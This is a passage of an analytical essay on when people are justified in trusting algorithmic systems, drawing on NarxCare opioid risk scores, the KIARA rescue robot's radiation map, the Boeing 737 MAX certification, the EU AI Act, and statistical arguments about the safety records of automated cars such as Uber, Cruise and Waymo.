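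American regulators had not required similar tests of NarxCare. In 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance that identified this kind of software for future regulation, but according to McElfresh and colleagues, the agency had not enforced the guidance as of July 2023. Hospitals therefore could not assume that anyone had validated such a tool before they began to use it.

### Which outputs to review

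Durán argues that an indicator was missing in Kathryn's case, because people judged NarxCare reliable without checking whether it kept different individuals' drugs apart. Developers can hardly add a technical check for a problem they do not know about, so he wants the relevant community to debate the algorithm's merits and examine its outputs. He calls this an "epistemic precautionary principle". Under it, Kathryn's physicians would have compared the score with her medical history before acting on it.

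Durán recognises that checking every output would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. He therefore limits the scrutiny to critical cases, such as a flag that marks someone as a drug shopper. How much work this saves depends on how many patients the score flags. If N is the number of patients, π the share who will have the outcome, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the number of flags is

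N × [π × s + (1 − π) × (1 − c)].

The second term in the brackets gives the false flags. The table assumes 100,000 patients, of whom 1 percent will die of an overdose. The true rate is probably far lower, which would make the share of false flags even higher. The last row uses the share of patients in the first state who scored at least 500.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false | Deaths among unflagged patients |
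|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 and 81 percent (first state) | 570 | 18,810 | 97 percent | 430 |
| 63 and 41 percent (second state) | 630 | 58,410 | 99 percent | 370 |
| 15.8 and 98.2 percent (500 or more) | 158 | About 1,770 | 92 percent | 842 |

If each review takes 15 minutes, staff need about 4,800 hours for the flags in the first row and about 480 hours for those in the last. The second workload is manageable, but about eleven flags would be false for every correct one. A flag counts as false if the patient does not die of an overdose, but some of these patients may still be at risk, so reviewers cannot dismiss them all.

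The last column shows a problem for Durán's limit. In the stricter system, 842 of the 1,000 people who die never get a flag, so nobody reviews their scores. A low score for a patient in great danger can be as grave an error as a high score for Kathryn, but it doesn't look critical to anyone at the time. A clinic could find some of these errors by also reviewing a random sample of low scores, or by checking the earlier scores of patients who later overdosed.

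### Scrutiny before and after the harm

Durán's condition covers both a doctor checking a patient's score before acting on it and a community debating the algorithm, usually after something has gone wrong. The doctor's check could have prevented Kathryn's discharge. NarxCare lists the prescriptions behind a score, and a user can bring up each prescriber's full name and address. A staff member who read the list with Kathryn might have noticed within minutes that vets were among the prescribers.

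Szalavitz published Kathryn's story a year after the hospital discharged her, while Kathryn was still trying to clear her record. McElfresh and colleagues called for better validation two years later. Durán cites Szalavitz for the claim that the physicians' failure to cross-check was the main cause of the error, but Szalavitz's article puts more emphasis on the secrecy of the scores and on doctors' fear of prosecution for prescribing too much.

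Once people know that pets' prescriptions can affect an owner's score, they can address the problem without further debate. Durán himself suggests technical checks in a footnote, including one that monitors whether an algorithm still distinguishes between individuals who take different drugs. Some states already require NarxCare to mark animals' prescriptions with a paw print or similar icon. Apparently the prescriptions still count towards the owner's score, so the icon helps only if the doctor looks beyond the number. Leaving them out of the calculation would also protect patients whose doctors check only the score. Scrutiny is useful here mainly because it can reveal an error nobody had considered, which a program can then check for.

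### Whether doctors believe the patient

Kathryn knew better than anyone which drugs she had taken, but Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that scores like hers make doctors less likely to believe the patients they describe. Pozzi draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who defines *testimonial injustice* as giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. In Pozzi's view, doctors treat the score as a marker of trustworthiness, and it can then override what the patient says. She cites a study in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying database profiles unless the patients had a verifiable acute condition.

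This is a serious problem for strengthened social scrutiny, because the review depends on testimony that people doubt because of the score. A doctor who suspects Kathryn of misusing drugs may hear "those are my dogs' prescriptions" as an excuse. Unlike the witness in Robert Williams's case, Kathryn had information of her own, but her reviewers had a reason to discount it.

The score gives them much less reason than they may think. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the sensitivity divided by the share of other patients who are flagged. For the overdose score, that is 57 / 19 = 3 in the first state and 63 / 59, or about 1.07, in the second. A flag in the second state should therefore hardly change a doctor's opinion. Even a large ratio would be evidence only about overdose risk, and a patient at high risk can still be telling the truth.

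Pozzi grants that doctors may disbelieve a patient when they have good grounds. Some patients hide drug misuse, and a score could in principle protect people whom doctors distrust out of prejudice. WIRED notes that doctors are more likely to refuse pain medication to Black patients and to suspect them of seeking drugs. But Jennifer Oliva's *Dosing Discrimination* argues that the scores worsen discrimination by race, sex and health. Without a test of how NarxCare affects care, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

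*Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023) follows Oliva in listing travel distance, sexual abuse and criminal history among the factors behind the scores. The company had mentioned some data of this kind in its marketing, but in 2021 it told WIRED that the scores used only the state databases. None of these factors is among the nine inputs in the later manual. Pozzi's argument does not depend on these details, because a doctor can give too much weight to a count of pharmacies as easily as to a secret formula.

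The same paper argues that Kathryn also suffered *hermeneutical injustice*, which occurs when people lack shared concepts that fit someone's experience. On this view, the system determines what counts as misuse, and neither patients nor doctors can effectively challenge it. Testimonial injustice seems to fit Kathryn's case better, because she could have explained her dogs' prescriptions in plain words if anyone had told her what was in the record and listened. Hospitals could routinely show flagged patients the prescriptions on their record and ask which are theirs.

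Durán is aware of the problem, since *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) uses NarxCare as an example of a system that affects how much a physician trusts a patient's testimony. Durán's reply to Humphreys recommends reviews but doesn't connect them with this problem, although the reviews would work much better if the patient could take part.

### When the community approves a faulty system

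Stronger social scrutiny can also protect a bad algorithm. Durán writes that the community can override a decision to revoke trust in NarxCare if it confirms that the system is reliable. He presumably means a community that has investigated the error and found it isolated. But his condition, as stated, sets no standard for the evidence and does not define who belongs to the community.

Suppose that doctors, pharmacists, state officials and Bamboo Health all approve of NarxCare, while patients with chronic pain complain about it. If the community consists of the professionals, its approval overrides the complaints. Many of those professionals have reasons to approve that are unrelated to accuracy. Authorities can prosecute doctors who prescribe to patients with high scores, so following the score is safer for the doctor even when the score is wrong. State officials chose the system, and Bamboo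 Health sells it.

Durán could answer that approval counts only if the community has good methods. That would solve the problem, but then the methods would justify the trust, and the approval would add little. A weaker version of his condition seems better. A community's doubts should be enough to suspend trust in an algorithm for the kind of case in question, but its approval should restore that trust only after someone has tested and repaired the fault. For NarxCare, that would mean recalculating scores without animals' prescriptions and counting how many patients' scores change. Official certifiers, who approve systems on behalf of others, need a similar rule.

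Durán and Jongsma (2021) suggest another safeguard in an earlier paper, *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They argue that a physician is justified in acting on an algorithm's results only if the algorithm is reliable, but that reliability alone is not enough. Even if everyone agreed that NarxCare was reliable, the hospital would still have needed a reason to stop treating Kathryn's pain.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

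A review helps only if the reviewer notices the mistake. Reviewers may miss it because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence counts against it. Experiments with doctors suggest that this bias is strong, though the experiments involved diagnoses, not opioid scores.

In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored about 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the others. All of the physicians had been trained in using AI, so their training did not fully protect them from the errors.

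Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without help. A standard model raised this by about 3 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray the biased model had relied on did not help significantly. An explanation did greatly help the students notice that a classifier relied on snow to identify wolves, perhaps because anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf.

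*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the same problem among 27 radiologists who rated breast scans with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The most experienced group rated 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

These results suggest that a general instruction to double-check is a weak safeguard. But Kathryn's doctors had an easier task than the radiologists, because they could find the answer in a list of names without making a difficult judgement. Asking doctors a specific question, such as who each prescription was for, would probably catch more errors than asking them to consider the score carefully. It might also help if doctors wrote down their own assessment before seeing the score. Bamboo Health instead recommends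 that they look at Narx Scores early in the visit.

### Reporting errors

If reviewers miss an error, patients may still report it. WIRED found that the company left complaints to the states, and that some states had no way to correct a record. Ward said the company ignored him when he wrote to it directly. Kathryn's story is in the AI Incident Database, a public archive, but under an entry about poor validation and biased data, so someone looking for mistakes about pets could easily overlook it.

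Scattered complaints can hide a systematic fault. Suppose that NarxCare scores 5 million people, that pets distort the scores of one in 10,000, and that one in 100 of those affected finds the cause and complains. That makes 500 distorted scores but only five complaints. If the complaints go to 50 state offices, most offices receive none and few if any receive two. Unless the offices shared their reports, nobody would see that the error was repeated, so nobody could apply Durán's anti-bad-luck condition.

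Regulators do pool such reports for medical devices. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82 percent of them. Mistakes in how people used the device accounted for only 7 percent, but were about four times as likely to cause harm. Kathryn's case seems to have involved both a data problem, in a record that mixed her drugs with her dogs', and a mistake in use, by a hospital that acted on the score without checking it.

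Reports of this kind can show what kinds of failure occur, which developers don't know when an indicator is missing. A single report about a dog would have been enough to suggest checking every owner's record. The reports can't be used to work out how often a device fails, because nobody knows how many failures go unreported.

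## A rescue robot's radiation map and the role of certifiers

A doctor who doubts a NarxCare score can ask the patient about it. A police officer steering a robot through a suspected bomb laboratory has no such check on the robot's radiation map, because the map is meant to save people from going in to measure. The officer must decide whether to trust the map while knowing little about how it works.

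The robot comes from KIARA, a German research project that began in 2022. Its partners developed AI functions for remote-controlled robots that emergency services could send towards a "dirty bomb", an explosive device containing radioactive material. TU Darmstadt's *Cooperative Project KIARA* explains that existing remote controls require intensive training and put operators under great stress. The AI functions were meant to help with tasks such as exploring rooms, recognising objects and opening doors.

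### What the map cannot show

Energy Robotics' *KI-Assistenz zur roboterunterstützten Aufklärung und Abwehr akuter radiologischer Gefahrenlagen (KIARA)* describes the operator's interface, which the company built. The interface can show live video, a three-dimensional model of the surroundings, labels on detected objects and a flat map of the radiation. Emergency workers tried it in simulated missions in March 2023 and June 2024. The robot maker Telerob built a prototype of the map into its own control station but still had to turn the prototype into a product. The map therefore had no record of real missions to justify trusting it.

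Schmidt and Blatt, whose research KIARA funded, point out that the map's designers made it for radiation from solid objects, so it cannot show radiation from other sources, which may also be present in a contaminated laboratory. They add that the map cannot show whether gamma radiation overlaps with alpha or beta radiation.

Alpha radiation is particularly dangerous because it hardly travels. Meza, Horan and Macris (2024), in *Radiation Surveys in Active Nuclear Facilities with Heterogeneous Collaborative Mobile Robots*, note that a sensor more than a few centimetres away cannot detect it, although it can kill someone who inhales or swallows the source. They considered a single robot impractical for a full survey, so they designed a team of different robots.

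Suppose one suspected laboratory in ten contains a powder that emits almost only alpha radiation, and the map never shows it. A clean map is no evidence about the powder, so the risk is still 10 percent. An officer who thinks the map would reveal the powder 99 times in 100 would put the risk at about 0.1 percent, when it is actually about 90 times higher. Even if the map is right about every solid source it was built to find, the officer could still send a colleague in without a mask.

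### "Door, 100%"

Schmidt and Blatt argue that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together, and they illustrate this with a label from the robot's screen. When the object recogniser marks something as "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may conclude that it is a door beyond reasonable doubt. A developer is more cautious because she knows that the percentage is only the program's own score and that the program has weaknesses.

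Suppose 950 of 1,000 such labels are correct. The novice believes them all, so 95 percent of his beliefs are true. The developer compares each label with the video and rejects 40 of the 50 wrong labels, along with 20 correct ones by mistake. This leaves her with 940 beliefs, of which 930, or about 99 percent, are true. If the task requires 98 percent, only the developer's beliefs are justified.

Schmidt and Blatt use "computer reliability" for how often the system's outputs match the facts, and "human-computer reliability" for the reliability of the whole process. The distinction is useful because a program would otherwise seem to get worse whenever a careless person used it.

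It also means that certifiers can't approve the radiation map for general use, only for officers trained to know when to distrust it. This raises the generality problem again, because "trained officers" includes both those who passed the course last week and those who have forgotten it.

### Reasons that users can give

Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek want people to have reasons for thinking that a process is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt agree, because an officer in charge of an operation cannot step outside her own point of view to see whether the map is reliable. She needs reasons she can give to herself and to others, so Schmidt and Blatt read computational reliabilism as a practical theory for people in her position.

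Durán and Formanek's sources of reliability are little help to her, because she cannot assess a validation study or a robustness analysis herself. Hundreds of developers may have worked on KIARA's AI components, with no clear record of how well each tested their work. She could ask an expert, but non-experts find it hard to choose one, and experts vary. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want most users to rely on *certifiers*, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards. They think people are usually justified in trusting certifiers in liberal democracies, where free speech allows outsiders to expose misconduct.

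Certifiers can do this job only if developers give them what Schmidt and Blatt call a *construction model*. It describes the main parts of the system, how they work together, the crucial design choices, the problems that developers foresee in particular uses, and what they have done about those problems. The table gives three hypothetical entries for KIARA, and the measures in it are only examples.

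| Foreseen problem | What an operator might wrongly believe | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation from powder, liquid or gas | A clean map means that the air is safe | Require breathing protection until someone has tested samples |
| Gamma radiation overlaps with alpha or beta radiation | The source emits only gamma radiation | Measure again with a probe at close range |
| A wrong label gets a high score | "100%" means certainty | Show how often such labels were right in tests |

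The certifier would also have to check that operators learn all this, since a warning in a file does not change what an officer believes. KIARA's own work included certification, and Energy Robotics contributed to an overview of approval and certification procedures. ITAS's *AI-assisted exploration robots* (2023) describes a plan for a blueprint of ethical standards, which the institute hoped would also suit other robots.

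Construction models bring back some of the transparency that computational reliabilism was supposed to make unnecessary. Schmidt and Blatt accept this, and cite Alvarado's point that people need to know something about how a system works to understand where its errors might come from. But the map can remain epistemically opaque in Humphreys' sense, because a certifier can know that it was designed for solid sources without being able to follow the computation that produced it. Durán could count the construction model as another reliability indicator, as he could explanations such as LIME's.

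### Judging people and machines as a team

Durán has since moved in a similar direction. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) applies computational reliabilism to a person and an AI system working together. The person who needs the justification is now a third party, such as a patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis that a doctor reached with a computer's help.

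They propose *complementarity* as one reliability indicator. A human-machine team achieves it on a set of cases if the team's average loss, a measure of its errors, is lower than that of either the person or the machine working alone. A record of complementarity is a reason to think the person and the machine correct each other's mistakes.

Ferrario and colleagues do not treat outperforming both the person and the machine as necessary for a team's reliability, because nobody can improve on a perfect machine. It is not sufficient either, because two very poor judges can be slightly less poor together. It is also uncommon. They cite an analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than 100 studies, in which teams on average did not beat the better of the person and the machine, and did significantly worse in tasks that involved predictions or decisions.

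Complementarity across a whole set of cases can also hide failures in part of that set. In this invented example, a doctor, a program and the two together diagnose the same 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a rare disease.

| Who decides | Errors among 950 common cases | Errors among 50 rare cases | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Program alone | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Doctor with program | 50 | 10 | 60 |

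The team makes the fewest errors overall, so it achieves complementarity. But it does worse than the program on common cases and worse than the doctor on rare ones, so a patient with the rare disease would be better off with the doctor alone. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want developers to report results for subgroups as well as overall.

An SIS-Error would hardly affect the measure either, unless the loss function gave the error enormous weight. People can also calculate complementarity only afterwards, when the correct answers are known. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make it a legal target, and to require monitoring, incident reports and fresh validation after updates. These requirements are more likely than complementarity to reveal a rare error, but usually only after it has happened once.

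They also ask whether the gain is worth the effort. If Δ is the reduction in loss, c the cost of the extra work and λ the smallest reduction an institution requires per unit of cost, the gain is worthwhile when Δ is greater than λ × c. In a forensic laboratory where the examiner and the software nearly always agree, a second look may only delay trials. This test is reasonable for ordinary errors, but it could lead a laboratory to drop the check that would have caught a disastrous mistake too rare to appear in Δ.

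### Who can answer for an opaque tool

Certifiers may also help with an objection in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen 2023). Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, and many philosophers hold that this requires trust as well as reliance. A climber who relies on a rope is disappointed if it breaks, but a colleague who invents data betrays the people who trusted her. Only someone who can take responsibility can be trusted in this sense.

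Ordinary instruments fit this account. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope trusts its designers, who do understand it. But if an AI system is essentially opaque, nobody fully understands how it reaches its results. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full responsibility for it, and that the chain of trust therefore breaks. She grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use such tools, but objects that they don't distinguish trust from reliance or discuss responsibility.

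One of her examples is a printed sticker that makes image classifiers label a picture as a toaster, whatever else is in it. A scientist will notice when a program labels a seagull as a toaster, but may miss an equally serious mistake that is less absurd, and cannot look inside the program to check for one.

Koskinen allows an exception for systems that only suggest hypotheses, because scientists can justify the hypotheses in other ways. BenevolentAI's suggestion of baricitinib is an example, since the evidence for the drug came from trials. KIARA's map is different, because officers would act on it directly.

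Koskinen's argument seems to require too much understanding. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, yet they could still hold someone responsible for the drug's purity, the dose and the tests. A certifier could similarly take responsibility for how it tested the map and which officers it approved the map for. The officer needs someone who has looked for ways the map could mislead her and who will suffer consequences for not looking properly. She doesn't need the certifier to vouch for every step of the computation, which it could not do. Koskinen could reply that a certifier can answer only for dangers that somebody recognised, which is a serious limit when errors are rare.

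### What the regulator was not told about the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was a certified aircraft with a rare and catastrophic fault. A program called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed pitched too high. It relied on only one of two sensors at a time. False readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. By then the fleet had made several hundred thousand flights, so the crashes hardly changed the share of flights that ended safely.

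The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives investigated how this happened in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It found that Boeing had withheld important facts from the FAA:

- In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he considered the result catastrophic. Safety assessments assumed a response within about four seconds.
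- In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the extension to low speeds. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived this group.

Because of the deception, manuals and training for American airlines did not explain MCAS.

Aviation engineers rate each possible failure by its consequences, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. A "major" failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a "catastrophic" one may happen at most about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as only major, because it expected pilots to correct it in time. That rating made a single sensor acceptable. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's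 simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off in the cockpit.

This supports Schmidt and Blatt's view that certifiers must assess people and machines together. MCAS did what its designers had specified for the reading it received. The mistake was about what pilots would understand and do in the few seconds they had. The simulator result was a foreseen problem that belonged in a construction model, and disclosing it there would have given the FAA a strong reason to reject the rating.

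But a certifier who knows about a fault can still react too slowly. According to the House committee, the FAA estimated in December 2018, after the first crash, that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later.

Indonesian investigators found that MCAS had also pushed the nose down on the same aircraft's flight before the first crash. The crew on that earlier flight managed to switch off the motor that moved the tail, but their maintenance report left out important details. By Durán's anti-bad-luck condition, the recurrence on the next flight was strong evidence of a systematic fault, but it came too late to save the people on board.

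### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes much of the construction model a legal duty for *high-risk* systems, such as those that identify people by their faces or help decide who gets a job. Before selling such a system, the company that provides it must write technical documentation covering the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the tests, the system's limits, foreseeable unintended outcomes and the measures for human oversight. Ferrario and colleagues point out that the Act also requires a plan for monitoring the system after its release.

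The provider must also complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the provider has followed officially recognised standards. AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, goes through that product's existing procedure. Many users will therefore not get the independent testimony that Schmidt and Blatt want for them.

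These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Separate documentation duties for general-purpose AI models, which Schmidt and Blatt cite as a counterpart to construction models, have applied since August 2025.

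The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, so a provider may not dismiss a grave error merely because it is rare. However, the Act sets no maximum rate for such errors. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves most of the details to standards.

Existing standards are more precise about worn-out parts than about design mistakes. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, has four levels of strictness. At the highest, a safety function that runs continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Engineers calculate this rate for random hardware failures. For systematic faults, including those in software, the standard prescribes careful development and testing methods, because nobody can calculate how often an unknown mistake will cause harm. IEEE 7001, a transparency standard that Schmidt and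 Blatt cite, doesn't set failure rates, but it does set levels for what users, certifiers and accident investigators should be able to find out about an autonomous system.

A map that misses radioactive powder has a systematic fault, since it would miss the same powder on every mission. A certifier could calculate how often the robot's sensor breaks down without discovering this danger. To find it, the certifier would have to read about it in the construction model or think of testing the robot with powder.

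## Automated driving and the testing needed to show that errors are rare

KIARA's radiation map had no track record from real missions, but automated cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. Their makers cite this distance as evidence that grave errors are rare. The strength of this evidence depends on how rare the errors are relative to the distance driven. Two well-documented crashes involved faults that earlier driving had not exposed.

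### How two cars lost track of a pedestrian

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The table, from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her.

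| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Not moving, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
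| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. By then, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact. The operator, whose job was to intervene, had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment as a contributing factor.

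The other crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed a timeline from two outside investigations. Two seconds before the Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, its software had stopped tracking her consistently. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

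The software misclassified the collision as a side impact. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), this error led the car to pull over. It set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because a wheel was slipping, not because the software had detected that someone was trapped. Without the wheel slip, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

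The investigators of the Cruise crash found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense. Koopman therefore emphasises *functional insufficiencies*, weaknesses in a design that works as its developers intended. The same software would presumably have made the same mistake in the same circumstances, so neither crash was bad luck in Durán's sense. But each car's record contained few or no such circumstances. Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before Herzberg's death.

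### What a record without errors can show

If an algorithm makes a grave error with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−pn), which is about 5 percent when pn is 3. So if p is greater than 3/n, the chance of n trials without an error is less than 5 percent. After n trials without an error, statisticians therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that p is at most about 3/n. They call this the *rule of three*.

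For Uber's 50,000 trips, 3/n is 6 in 100,000. Even if every trip had gone perfectly without any help from the operators, the record would have been compatible with a fatal error about once in 17,000 trips.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths in 2016 for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars are no worse, a company needs

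n = 3 / 0.0000000109 = about 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. If one person dies during the test, the distance rises to about 435 million miles.

The rule of three gives the shortest possible test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate accurately, or to show that it is 20 percent lower than human drivers'.

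| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if nothing goes wrong in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 percent lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20 percent chance that the test misses a real improvement. Larger improvements take far fewer miles to confirm. By the same formula, a company would need roughly 1.1 billion miles to show that its cars halve the death rate, but 215 billion to show that they lower it by 5 percent.

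### Failure rates that nobody can test

Showing by testing that errors are rare enough is easier for cars than for aircraft. At 25 mph, human drivers cause about one death in 3.7 million hours, whereas the standard for airliners is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion failure-free hours to confirm that an airliner meets that standard, or about 340 years with 1,000 machines running constantly.

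Butler and Finelli made this general point in 1993, in the paper where they also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. They also considered models that extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its faults. These models don't avoid the problem, because nobody can check whether the trend continues down to failure rates too low to observe.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year using Bayesian reasoning. Suppose you start with no idea of the failure rate and treat every value as equally plausible. After n miles without a failure, the probability of driving another m miles without one is

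n / (n + m).

When m equals n, this probability is one half, so a car that has driven 275 million miles without killing anyone would have only an even chance of driving the next 275 million without a death. For a 95 percent chance, m can be at most n/19, or about 14 million miles. Under the same starting assumption, the probability that the failure rate is below 3/n is 95 percent, so the Bayesian calculation agrees with the rule of three.

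People usually have some idea of a car's safety before testing it, and a justified prior belief can greatly shorten the test. Suppose that a new car will cause either 0.5 or 5 deaths per 100 million miles, and that it drives 50 million miles without a death. A record this clean has a 78 percent probability at the safer rate and an 8 percent probability at the more dangerous one, so it multiplies the odds of the safer rate by about 9.5. If engineers had good reasons to give the safer rate a 90 percent probability before the test, that probability is now nearly 99 percent. The rule of three alone would give an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, which is too high to exclude the more dangerous rate.

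But if the engineers had given the safer rate only a 10 percent probability, its probability would now be about 51 percent. The conclusion depends heavily on where the initial figure came from. It could come from track tests, analysis of the design or the record of similar cars, and Durán would count much of this as a reliability indicator. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nearly all the support for an extremely low failure rate has to come from the prior. Someone who claims a rate of one failure in a billion hours after 10,000 hours of testing must have had almost all of her reasons before the tests began.

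### What Waymo's record shows

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had 55 test cars and 1.3 million miles of automated driving. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table uses Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers on similar streets. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates, and the intervals are calculated as if Waymo's crashes were independent and the human figures were exact.

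| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 percent |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 percent |

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used peer-reviewed methods and crash reports that it must file with the federal government, so outsiders can check much of it. It adjusts the figures for human drivers to match the parts of each city where its cars drive. It also raises the injury figures for human drivers because people don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. It cannot fully adjust for the time of day, and human drivers crash more often late at night.

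The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has since made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. This figure is based on 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles (Carrier Management, 2026). The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers'.

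The overall result is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver on the streets where they operate. That average includes people who drive drunk or half asleep, so the result is weaker evidence about how the cars compare with a careful driver.

The study covered only Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes the IIHS report as warning that the present system of data collection "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion of automated vehicles. If a company doesn't publish its mileage, outsiders can't calculate its crash rate or apply the rule of three.

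Regulators also need to learn about individual failures. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash in San Francisco. Cruise acknowledged that this was partly because it had not told the state, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Without that information, the state could have recorded a collision caused by another driver and missed the fault in Cruise's car that made it worse.

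### What can be said about deaths

Waymo's fleet has driven almost the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. At the 2013 national death rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance the fleet has driven. However, Waymo's published table combines fatal crashes with those that caused serious injuries. It also leaves out cases whose police reports the company has not yet obtained.

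If none of the three crashes in that category was fatal, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national death rate. If all three were fatal, the upper limit rises to about 2.9. The mileage alone therefore cannot yet show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes motorways and country roads.

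The 95 percent fall in serious crashes suggests a large fall in deaths. If about one in 20 serious crashes with human drivers is fatal, and the same proportion holds for Waymo, its three serious crashes imply about 0.06 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. It is reasonable to expect some improvement, but the 0.06 figure depends on the proportion being the same.

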